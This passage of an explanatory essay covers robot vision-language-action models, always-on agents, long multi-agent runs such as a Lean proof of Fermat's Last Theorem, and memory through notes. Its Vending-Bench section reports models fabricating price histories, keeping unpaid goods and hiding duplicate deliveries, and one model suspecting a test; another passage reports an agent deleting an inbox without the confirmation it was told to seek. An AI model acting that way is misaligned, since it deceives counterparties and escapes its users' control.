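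Brohan and colleagues also removed parts of the training to find out where this ability came from. They measured success in unfamiliar conditions:

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, starting from random weights | 9% | not tested |
| Pretrained on the web, then trained on robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Pretrained on the web, then trained on robot and web data together | 44% | 63% |

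Without pretraining, the same robot data was almost useless in new conditions. But Brohan and colleagues found that web data gave RT-2 no new physical skills. It only helped the robot apply the skills in its demonstrations to more things. For example, RT-2 used what it had learned from web data to choose an object that would serve as a hammer, then picked it up using a skill learned from robot data.

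Later experiments attribute robots' abilities to a similar mix of sources. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes how Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on both robot and web data for long household tasks such as making beds and sorting objects. The company collected about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots in roughly a hundred homes, then tested the model in homes that were not in the training data. Those 400 hours supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training, and the rest came from other kinds of robot and from the web.

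When the researchers left out the data from other robots, the model got much worse at cleaning. Leaving out the web data made little difference to its average performance on the same chores, but it made the model worse at choosing the next step and at identifying kinds of object that weren't in its robot data. After training in about a hundred homes, the model did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had trained there.

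Movements can also transfer between bodies. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026) folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, even though all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller hobby robots. The model had already used the industrial arms for other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a method for learning from many robot bodies at once. Parada says that a small version of Gemini Robotics 2 can now adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples.

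A model can adapt to a new robot body and still fail often. Google DeepMind (2026) tested the small model on two robots that were absent from its earlier training, increasing the hours of data it received per task. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the other. With the same hours of new data, the previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. The newer model therefore learned far more from each hour, either because it had learned more beforehand or because its design was better. This gives some hope that robots will need less new data over time, but a robot that fails a quarter of the time is still too unreliable to be much help in a kitchen.

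### How well the robots work

Google DeepMind published unusually detailed results for Gemini Robotics 2. All of the figures below come from a single set of weights, which controlled both a humanoid robot and a pair of arms on a stand:

| Task | Hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Insert a part precisely | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Pick up an object from a shelf | Five fingers, with the robot moving its whole body | 76.3% |
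| Pick up an object from the floor | Five fingers, with the robot moving its whole body | 45.7% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Close a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |

Progress since then has been quick. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 after testing it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it improved on an earlier model from 5% to 100% at picking up pastries with tongs, from 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, and from 0% to 40% at folding trousers. These gains are hard to compare with the July results. For instance, the earlier model scored 0% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, but Google had reported 32% for Gemini Robotics 2 on a dustpan task in July, so either the test or the earlier model must have differed.

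The new model has also controlled a humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, and it succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took, or whether it kept up with the line.

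A rate of 96% is impressive for a robot and poor for a factory. If failures are independent, the chance of completing n tasks in a row is

0.96ⁿ

which is about 44% for 20 tasks and under 2% for 100. To have an even chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without a mistake, a robot would need to succeed 99.93% of the time on each.

Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies that build the robots, and most companies publish less than Google does. Utomo found no success rates from Figure or Tesla, which both make humanoids. Tests by outsiders tend to show worse results. Many models succeed about 95% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) made modest changes to these tasks, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position, and success fell below 30%. Some models did equally well without the instruction, so they had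 apparently learned what usually happens in each scene and were not using the instruction.

Longer tasks are even harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, teams competed on 50 simulated household chores, many of which take several minutes and involve moving between rooms. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. Newer models would presumably do better, but the result shows that a robot that has learned to make a bed can still be far from able to do housework in general.

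### Robots that learn from practice

A robot that only imitates demonstrations inherits the demonstrator's speed, and it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence addressed this in 2025 with a method called Recap, which it used to train a model called π*0.6. The robot first attempts the task on its own, and a person takes over when it gets into trouble. A second network then learns from the recordings to estimate how many more steps the robot needs to succeed. The method scores each stretch of movement by how far it shortened the remaining work:

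advantage = (steps needed before) − (steps needed after) − (steps used)

Suppose a robot making coffee is expected to need 500 more steps. If it needs only 400 after the next 50, the advantage is 500 − 400 − 50 = 50, so it did better than expected. If it spills the grounds and needs 520 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −70. The researchers label every movement in the recordings as good or bad based on its advantage, then retrain the model on all of them so that it learns what each kind looks like. When the robot is working, they always prompt the model for good movements.

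This more than doubled the work the robot completed in an hour and roughly halved its failures on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry. One robot made coffee for 13 hours in a day. The system therefore has a form of continual learning, but its weights stay fixed between rounds of retraining, like a chatbot's, and people still decide when the robot practises, mark the outcomes and run the retraining.

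Physical Intelligence's customers follow a simpler version of this cycle. They record demonstrations, train the model, run it on their robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes failures such as a garment that was inside out and an ingredient that kept falling out of a scoop. One company spent four days on this cycle before its robot could smooth the edges of parts used to build more robots of the same kind. That is quick by factory standards, but much slower than showing a new employee how to do the task.

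Software is starting to do some of the work. According to 智东西, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon used footage of real scenes to build simulations in which Gemini Robotics 2.5 could practise thousands of variations. Argon also analysed videos of failed attempts, suggested causes, and tested possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. Practice is much faster in simulation, but it works best for rigid objects because cloth, liquids and friction are hard to simulate accurately.

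### What remains hard

Screwing in a bulb is much harder for a robot than unscrewing one because the threads have to line up while the hand turns, and people do this largely by feel. When the neuroscientist Roland Johansson numbed a volunteer's fingertips, she took several times as long to light a match, even though she could see her hands. Most vision-language-action models also have to rely on vision without touch. Some robot hands have touch sensors, but the web has almost no recordings of pressure on skin to train on, and no other source of touch data matches the web's billions of pictures.

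Collecting such recordings would be expensive but would require no new idea. Adding touch therefore meets some of the tests for an engineering problem. But nobody has yet shown that, with more investment in touch data, models would keep improving as steadily as they have with text and images.

Dexterity looks more clearly like a matter of time and effort. In July the two-fingered gripper did better than the five-fingered hand on most tasks, even though the hand has 22 separate joint movements and can in principle do far more. A more capable hand gives the model more to learn and more ways to go wrong. Four months later, further training with the same general approach had produced large gains on tasks with tongs, ribbons and clothes. Parada says that Google is still working towards human-level dexterity, and folding trousers successfully 40% of the time is a long way from it, but the current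 methods are still producing improvements.

Reliability is harder to judge. Utomo quotes a roboticist who says that it is easy to write a program that folds T-shirts 90% of the time, but that reaching 99% is "incredibly, incredibly more complex". The remaining failures have many unusual causes, each of which rarely appears in the training data.

Driverless cars offer a precedent. Several of them drove through a mock city in a 2007 competition, but Waymo did not open a service without safety drivers to the general public until 2020. Time and money may have been enough to close that gap, but deep learning also arrived in those years, so it is equally possible that the methods of 2007 could not have succeeded. Unlike a car on a motorway, a kitchen robot can safely stop and ask for help.

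The robot's body is less of an obstacle than it looks. In 2024 Fu, Zhao and Finn built a wheeled robot with two arms for about $32,000 and, with a person guiding its arms, used it to cook, clean and do laundry. For those chores, it mainly lacked a controller. Google's tests of its planner also point to control as a problem. The planner succeeded 74% of the time when a person operating a robot remotely carried out its steps, and 60% when an action model did. Better control could therefore close at least some of the gap without new hardware. However, the person may also have corrected vague instructions, and the 26% failure rate with a person operating the robot suggests that planning needs work too. Durable hands, batteries and reliable connections are still problems, but manufacturers know how to work on them. For example, some of Physical Intelligence's early customers had trouble with their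 network connections, which Google's smaller model avoids by running on the robot itself.

The amount of training data needed is the hardest obstacle to classify as either a practical expense or a fundamental problem. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained DYNA-2 on over a million hours of first-person video of people, or about 170 years of waking life. By comparison, a four-year-old who can handle most household objects has been awake for about 18,000 hours. Video of people is much cheaper than robot data, but it doesn't record how hard someone grips a jar, and the model still has to learn how human movements correspond to a robot's.

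The comparison with the child matters little if the aim is a robot that works, because a company can collect the data once and copy the result into every robot it sells. But no method is known to produce a robot that picks up new skills as quickly as a child does, and a principle may well be missing. Chollet and people who define intelligence by competence have the same disagreement about learning efficiency, and giving a system a body does not by itself resolve it.

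A shortage of data may also help explain Moravec's paradox. People have written down an enormous amount of their reasoning but have recorded almost nothing of what their muscles did. This may be part of the reason language models are better at proofs than at changing light bulbs, in addition to the fact that movement has been evolving for longer than reasoning. If the shortage of data is the main cause, robots should keep improving quickly as companies collect more, whereas if movement is hard in itself, the gains should slow well short of human skill even with plenty of data. The results from 2026 slightly favour the first explanation, but they cover only a few months and mostly short tasks.

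### Whether a body makes a model think better

No published result clearly shows that learning to control a robot makes a language model reason better about questions unrelated to robots, as one might expect if intelligence depended on acting in the physical world. Engineers mostly worry that it will make the model reason worse. *World Action Agent* (2026) warns that training a model to predict robot actions may weaken its general understanding and reasoning, since models often forget some of what they learned when they are trained further. RT-2's developers kept web data in the training mixture partly to prevent this.

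Some engineers try to preserve the model's general abilities by having a separate component produce the movements. *World Action Agent* describes systems in which the model only sketches a path for the hand or states a constraint, such as keeping a cup upright, and the other component turns this into movement. Physical Intelligence found a different remedy in 2025. When it attached a new action generator to a pretrained model and trained both together, corrections based on the untrained generator's errors disrupted what the model already knew, and the robot followed instructions less well. The researchers then stopped these corrections from reaching the pretrained part, while still teaching that part to predict movements as tokens. The model learned faster and followed instructions better. The damage therefore seems to come from the training method rather than physical experience itself,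 so engineers can probably add a body without making the model less intelligent.

Google's planner, ER 2, is the best candidate for a model that has benefited from being connected to a robot. It scored 78.5% on a test of questions about physical scenes, compared with 73.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general-purpose model of similar size. But Google built ER 2 from a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and tuned it for the kind of questions on the test. The planner also doesn't move anything itself, so its advantage may come from training on pictures and videos of robots, which needs no body. Specialising in robots doesn't reliably help even with robotics problems. ER 2's predecessor followed safety instructions only 47.2% of the time, while Anthropic's general-purpose Opus 5 scored 95.9% on the same test, though ER 2 later reached 97.9%.

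These comparisons are weak evidence that intelligence doesn't need a body, because robot data is a tiny share of what the models learn from and is added after most of their training. A model that acted in the world from the start of its training might turn out differently. So far, though, models trained without a body have helped robots more than robot data has helped the models. Pretraining on text and images made robots far better at handling unfamiliar situations, and a model without a body now designs their practice and diagnoses their mistakes.

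## Keeping an AI system running without pause

A household robot has to run for hours, and an agent that manages a company's orders has to run for months. Engineers can now keep AI systems running that long. But Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that the model in an "always-on" agent is idle most of the time. The agent wakes when something happens, does some work, saves what it will need later and goes back to sleep.

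### What wakes the agent, and what it wakes up with

A language model computes only when it receives a request, so ordinary software has to determine when to send one. In Anthropic's design, anything that might need the agent's attention, such as an incoming email or a finished download, adds a message to an event inbox, usually a database table. A separate program takes messages from the inbox and starts a run for them. If every source called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Timers also add events, so the agent can act even when nobody has contacted it.

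During a run, the agent repeatedly acts and observes the result until it has nothing left to do for the moment. A later run may begin with an empty context window, so the software has to supply saved notes and a list of unfinished goals. Without that list, the agent would be able to work but would have no record of what it was working on.

Long jobs also outgrow the context window. Compaction replaces old material with a summary, but Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. The company's hosted agents therefore keep a complete log of events outside the window, and the software can retrieve any part of it. Details omitted from the summary are still in the log, but a person or the system has to recognise that they matter.

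An AI agent costs almost nothing to keep waiting. On the platform described in Cloudflare's *Project Think*, a sleeping agent uses no computing power until an event arrives. Running an agent while it works has also become cheaper. On one benchmark of long programming tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

### One day, with a crash

Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, uses the example of an agent that keeps a manufacturer stocked with parts. An order can take weeks, most of which the agent spends waiting for people. One day of its work might look like this:

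| Time | Event | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | A timer goes off | Reads its goals and notes, sees that bolts are running low, and asks two suppliers for quotes |
| 9:40 | The first quote arrives | Records the price and waits for the other quote |
| 11:15 | The second quote arrives | Chooses the cheaper supplier and asks a manager to approve the price |
| 14:05 | The manager approves | Sends the order, but the server crashes before saving the supplier's reply |
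| 14:06 | A replacement process starts | Reads the log and works out where it had got to |
| 16:30 | The supplier asks where to deliver | Answers from its notes |
| 18:00 | A timer goes off | Checks for unanswered messages and summarises the day |

If each of these seven runs takes two minutes, the agent is active for 14 minutes, or about 1% of the day.

The crash destroys anything that existed only in the server's working memory. According to Cloudflare, a restart wipes out variables, running timers and open requests, but data in the agent's database survives. Durable execution, the method Prakash describes, relies on stored data surviving. The software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again from its saved record and skips the steps it had completed, so it doesn't ask for new quotes or contact the manager a second time.

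The order is harder to handle, because the log shows that the agent tried to send it but not whether it arrived. Resending it might double the number of bolts bought, but not resending it might stop production. A common solution is to give each order a unique number so that the supplier's system can detect and ignore repeats.

Prakash warns that a durable process can still produce the wrong result. If the supplier raises the price while the agent is waiting, the agent may restore its old plan exactly and carry it out even though it no longer makes sense.

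### Do the gaps matter?

A critic could say that nothing here operates persistently, because the agent is really a series of short-lived processes that read one another's notes. But every digital computer works in separate steps, which one can write as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ)

Here sₜ is everything stored in the machine at step t, xₜ is the input it receives, and f is the rule that produces the next state. The time between steps doesn't appear in the formula. Operating systems pause ordinary programs many times a second so others can use the processor. If pauses of a thousandth of a second don't make a program less intelligent, it is hard to see why a pause of an hour would, as long as the program resumes with the same state and receives the same input.

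In practice, an AI system often resumes from a pause with only part of its earlier state. GPT-6 Astra did much worse at unfamiliar games when it could carry forward only its own notes than when the software also preserved its reasoning. The lost information caused the drop in performance, since a pause that preserved everything would have changed nothing.

In some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient until instruments detect no electrical activity in the brain, then stop the circulation for perhaps half an hour. This is closer to a complete pause than sleep or ordinary anaesthesia, during which the brain remains active. Patients who recover well still have their memories and skills. Although they were not thinking during that half hour, nobody would say that a different intelligence woke up afterwards. Their cells stayed alive throughout, however, so these cases don't refute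 the enactive view, according to which intelligence requires continuous life rather than continuous thought.

A gap can still do harm because the world keeps changing while the agent is paused. A supplier who never replies creates no event, so the agent won't notice the silence unless a timer wakes it to check. Someone monitoring a patient's breathing can't check only once an hour. Engineers can deal with both problems by waking the system more often, up to many times a second for a robot. How much continuity a system needs therefore depends on how fast its surroundings change.

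### Thinking between tasks

Without the pauses, the system might also have more ideas. In the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern observes that people keep thinking when they have nothing particular to do, and that a pun or a solution sometimes comes to mind long after they stopped looking for it. Language models have no such background activity, and Gwern suspects that this and their inability to learn were why they had not yet produced a major breakthrough.

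Gwern proposes a daydreaming loop to fill the gap. Software picks two items at random from the system's memory and asks a model to find a connection that isn't obvious. Another model judges whether the result is new, coherent and useful. Good ideas go back into memory, where the loop can combine them with others. Most pairs will be useless, and there are very many of them:

number of pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

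A set of 10,000 items has about 50 million pairs, and each new item adds another 10,000. Gwern guesses that the search might use up to twenty times as much computing power as ordinary work, which few customers would want to pay for.

Research on people gives the proposal some support. Scientific American's *Escape from the Insipid* reports a Dartmouth College study of a network of brain regions that is active when the brain is unoccupied and may generate wandering thoughts. The study shows that the resting brain is active, but not that this activity is useful. In a more relevant experiment, published in 2004, Ullrich Wagner, Jan Born and colleagues gave people number puzzles with a hidden shortcut. After an eight-hour break, 59% of those who had slept discovered the shortcut, compared with 23% of those who had stayed awake. The groups were small. Everyone had also worked on the puzzles before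 the break, so the result supports continued processing of an unsolved problem more than random combinations of old memories.

Gwern doesn't report a test of the daydreaming loop. Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested a more limited idea in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025). They split mathematics problems into background information and a question, and let models work on the background before the question arrived. The models then needed only about a fifth as much computation after seeing the question to reach the same accuracy. Idle time is evidently useful for preparation when a system can guess what is coming, but this result doesn't show whether it produces original ideas. According to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic has also offered a feature called "dreaming" for its hosted agents, though offering the feature doesn't test whether it works.

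Gwern's premise that models don't make breakthroughs no longer holds. The proofs of autumn 2026 came from models that compute only when something sends them a request. Spontaneous thought may still help with choosing a problem, since, as Gwern points out, the most valuable connections may be ones that nobody would know to ask about. But even if such thought is essential to intelligence, it would not require a process that never stops, because a timer could start a daydreaming run every night.

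### Eleven days on one theorem

Osmani's *Long-running Agents* distinguishes a process that works on one job for hours or days from an agent whose identity outlasts any single job. Most of the impressive long runs so far have been processes working on one job.

Such a run can fail because of persistence, memory or judgement. Persistence fails if the process stops. Memory fails if the process keeps running but the information it needs never reaches the context window. Judgement fails if the system has the information and still chooses badly. These failures can be hard to tell apart from outside. Willison (2026) reproduces a complaint from someone who told a personal agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete an inbox and couldn't stop it from a phone. The agent kept running, so persistence had not failed. Whether memory or judgement failed depends on whether the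 instruction was still in the context window at the time.

In August 2026, agents running an internal version of Claude spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, so the task was to write out every step of the reasoning in Lean. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code. People offered only occasional advice about priorities. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 6,000 times, so no agent could have had more than a small fraction of the project in its context at once.

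Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the team had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. Prove2Me links each statement to the smaller statements that would imply it, and marks which ones the agents have proved. An agent starting work could look for an unproved statement and try to prove it, so the same structure served as both the project's saved state and its list of goals.

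The agents' judgement was uneven, as the day-by-day account in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, and the agents finished it that evening. They completed another step, estimated at weeks, in two hours and sixteen minutes. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had caught the error by working out an example before anyone built on the lemma. Lean would have rejected a faulty proof in any case, but few long projects have such a reliable check on every piece of work.

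A later experiment suggests that the number of days matters little. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens and with no researcher directing them. But they had a head start that included 47 proved lemmas and a list of 59 intermediate milestones. They shared work through an ordinary database instead of Prove2Me. Software also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of how long it had left, with encouragement to keep going.

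In earlier trials, about 100 persistent agents shared one machine, which ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine removed that limit without changing the model.

Other long projects have also succeeded. The company Axiom Math completed a large formalization in 24 days in 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel. Compilers, like proofs, are easy to test while they are being written.

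### Running a shop

Shops give much slower and less certain feedback. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. It starts with $500, finds suppliers and negotiates by email. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $9,235 for Opus 5.5, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. All four models could keep a business going for a simulated year, so that ability doesn't explain the differences in how much they earned.

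More capable models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 made less money than the older Opus 5, and 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available in November, ranked only twelfth. Fable suspected that it was being tested, remembered details from a paper about the benchmark, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. Its suspicion was partly correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers, but it didn't help Fable run the business well. Fable also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

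The September models made more worrying errors of judgement. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. Good memory does not prevent such errors, because saved notes can preserve bad decisions as well as good ones.

AI agents have had more trouble with real customers than with simulated ones. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. A second phase with newer models did better. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which appeared in December 2026, lets agents devise their own businesses and run them for profit. In early figures, a service called Santa Picked Up had made four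 sales and lost $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs had made two and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures are better evidence of how hard it is to find customers than of whether the agents can keep running.

### Code that gets worse with each change

An agent can also make its own later work harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) measures this by asking agents to write a program and then extend it several times. In one task, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other programming languages and more complex searches. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone will have to redo much of it. The benchmark has 36 such tasks, divided into 196 stages. After the first stage of a task, the agent starts each stage with the files from the previous one but not the conversation that produced them.

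None of the 15 models completed a whole task without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. That measure is strict, because an early mistake can count against every later stage. Ignoring tests carried over from earlier stages raises the figure to 28.1%. Performance also declined as the tasks went on. Across the models, the pass rate for core functions fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, while the cost of a stage more than doubled. Later stages may simply be harder, so Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. They gave each function a "mass":

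mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 2 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 100, so erosion is 200/300, or about 0.67, which is close to the agents' average of 0.68. The average in 473 programs from public repositories was 0.34.

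Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. Agents tended to add each new feature to an existing function instead of reorganising the program. In one case, Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step for agents as for people, but the comparison is rough because each agent step added a whole feature, while a human step may be a small correction.

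Telling the agents to avoid messy code helped at the start. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, though it also passed all the tests at fewer stages. In most cases the code still deteriorated at about the same rate afterwards. The continued deterioration suggests poor judgement about design, since the agents could read all the code they had to change. Memory may also have contributed, because they could not see why they had made their earlier choices. Repeating the experiment while giving the agents their old conversations or a file of design notes would show how much memory contributed.

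The models in this study are also older than the ones that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and some faults of long runs disappear with a new model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as its context window filled up. Anthropic's engineers added software that periodically gave it a fresh context, then found that Opus 4.5 didn't finish early, which made the software useless.

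## Learning through context and written notes

A system can get better at a task while following a rule that never changes. Sutton would still deny that an agent has learned anything by reading its notes each morning, because its weights are the same as the day before.

### How a fixed rule can learn

Suppose a machine has two levers. One pays out on 30% of pulls and the other on 70%, but the player doesn't know which is which. The player's rule is to pull each lever ten times and then stay with whichever has paid more often. The player wins half of the first 20 pulls on average, and usually about 70% of pulls after that. If someone swaps the levers before a new game, the player will usually find the better one again by following the same rule, because the information about which lever is better is in the record of past pulls, not in the rule.

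One can write any system of this kind as

aₜ = π(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history of everything the system has observed and done so far, π is the fixed rule, and aₜ is the next action. For a language model, π is the network with its fixed weights, and hₜ is the contents of the context window. The model's behaviour can improve because hₜ changes, even though π doesn't.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe agents in this way in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which turns their definition of intelligence into a formula:

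Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there (at most 1), and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it can do well across many of them only by learning from experience. The score does not depend on how the agent learns, so a rule with fixed weights and a long history could in principle score as high as any other. Nobody can calculate a real system's score, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment.

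A network whose weights keep changing fits the same description. Its starting weights and its training algorithm together make up a fixed rule, and its current weights are a kind of summary of its history. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, covers both kinds of learner with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

A learner starts with weights θ and saved material s, such as notes. After a new experience e, the update U gives it new weights θ′ and new saved material s′. A model with fixed weights has θ′ = θ, so it can keep what it learns only in the saved material, while a learner whose weights change can also keep it in the weights.

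They may still not learn equally well. A rule can make poor use of its history, and a context window holds only part of a long history. If Byrnes is right, a frozen network also has too few layers to rebuild a deep body of knowledge from text each time it needs that knowledge.

### Whether notes can amount to understanding

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, thinks memory is one of the biggest differences between language models and people. He writes in *What is agent memory?* (Downes, 2026) that in a person "the model is the memory". The brain never freezes its connections, and people's only separate storage is outside their heads, in things like sticky notes and textbooks.

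This difference can affect how a system uses what it knows. Someone who has learned that a colleague is allergic to nuts will probably remember it when choosing a restaurant. An agent with the same fact in a file has to decide to open the file, and choosing a restaurant may not prompt it to. Even if software puts every note into the context window, the agent still has to recognize which ones are relevant.

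*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* makes the objection more precise by listing what a system could do if it had internalised new information instead of merely storing it. For example, the system could revise outdated beliefs, combine new facts with older knowledge, bring up a fact that is relevant only by implication, and recognise gaps in what it knew. Researchers can test all of these abilities by observing a system's behaviour, whether it keeps its knowledge in weights or in notes.

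Downes's picture of the brain is also a little too simple. The brain has no notepad, but it stores different things in different ways. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, is especially important for new memories of events. People with damage to it offer a partial test of how much intelligence depends on forming such memories.

### Intelligence in people with amnesia

In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Molaison, known in research papers as H.M., was 27. Afterwards he could hold a conversation but soon forgot it had happened. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 two years later. An adult can therefore lose almost all ability to form lasting memories of events and still reason normally.

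H.M. is a good comparison for a language model in one way, because he had finished most of his education before he lost the ability to form new memories of events. But his brain was still changing. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember having tried it before. So his case doesn't show that a person can remain intelligent without any lasting learning. It also doesn't show whether intelligence could have developed without memories of events.

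In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues addressed the developmental question by describing three young people whose hippocampi had been damaged early in life. The damage occurred at birth in one and at age 9 in another, while published accounts of the third vary between birth and age 4. On scans, their hippocampi measured 43% to 61% of normal volume. According to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, even a 40% reduction may mean that nearly all the neurons in the hippocampus have died, though the patients had some tissue left.

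All three had great difficulty remembering events. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* reports that they still grew up with normal intelligence, literacy and general knowledge. One of them, known as Jon, went to an ordinary school until he was 18. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he had a verbal IQ of 108 and normal results on tests of language, perception and planning. In *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) call it a conundrum that such patients can learn facts that hold across many events while forgetting the events themselves.

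People with developmental amnesia can have normal intelligence and still struggle with daily life. Children with the condition often lose their belongings, get lost in familiar places and cannot give a reliable account of their day. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that they depend heavily on relatives and teachers and cannot become as independent as others their age. Jon found it hard to work, though he became a gardener's assistant.

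These cases are good evidence that intelligence can develop without reliable memories of events. They aren't evidence that it can develop without lasting learning, because the children learned a language, learned to read and picked up many facts. Jon's underlying knowledge grew for years while he kept little record of what happened, which makes him nearly the opposite of an agent that relies on notes. Such an agent may have a complete log of past events without any change in its underlying knowledge. H.M. is a closer comparison, because the agent had its equivalent of a childhood during training. If H.M. could have kept and used perfect notes, he might have held down many jobs, but we can't tell from his case whether he could have become an expert in a new field.

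### Learning a job from notes

A developer could try to make a model with fixed weights learn a job entirely by improving what it writes down. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The model does a task, and its context window fills up with what it finds out along the way.
2. It writes a few short notes that every later run will see, such as "this client wants reports in German".
3. It also writes longer documentation, which later runs open only when they need it.
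4. When the developer releases a better model, the new model takes over both, corrects them and shortens them.

Agents already do much of this kind of learning. Writing the notes is the difficult part, because the model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. "Use the method that worked last time" is useless to a copy that has no record of last time. The model also has to leave out anything the copy would have anyway.

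Developers could train this skill by reinforcement learning. The model would finish a task and write its notes, and then fresh copies would use them in further tasks. Its reward would be

reward = total score of the later runs − c × length of the notes

where c is a small charge for each token. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. Otherwise it might start writing to everyone in German.

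The short notes would eventually fill the context window. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens, keeps 600,000 free for the current task, and adds 500 tokens of notes after each of 20 tasks a day. The notes would fill the other 400,000 tokens in 40 days. If each note were instead a 50-token pointer to a longer document, the space would last 400 days. A successor with a larger window or more concise notes could extend this, so running out of space may not be a serious problem for a routine job.

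Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) tests half of this idea. The company gave a model a fixed set of good notes and trained it by reinforcement learning to use them. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models did better than leading models with the same notes. The gains persisted when the notes changed. These results suggest that models had been using notes poorly and that training can correct this. But the notes were good from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to write them. Engram also has an interest in the result, because it works on AI memory.

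Even with better notes, the model would gain information about its job between releases without becoming better at reasoning in general. That may be enough to remember how one company handles refunds, but perhaps not to master the kind of new field Byrnes has in mind.

### What a long memory costs

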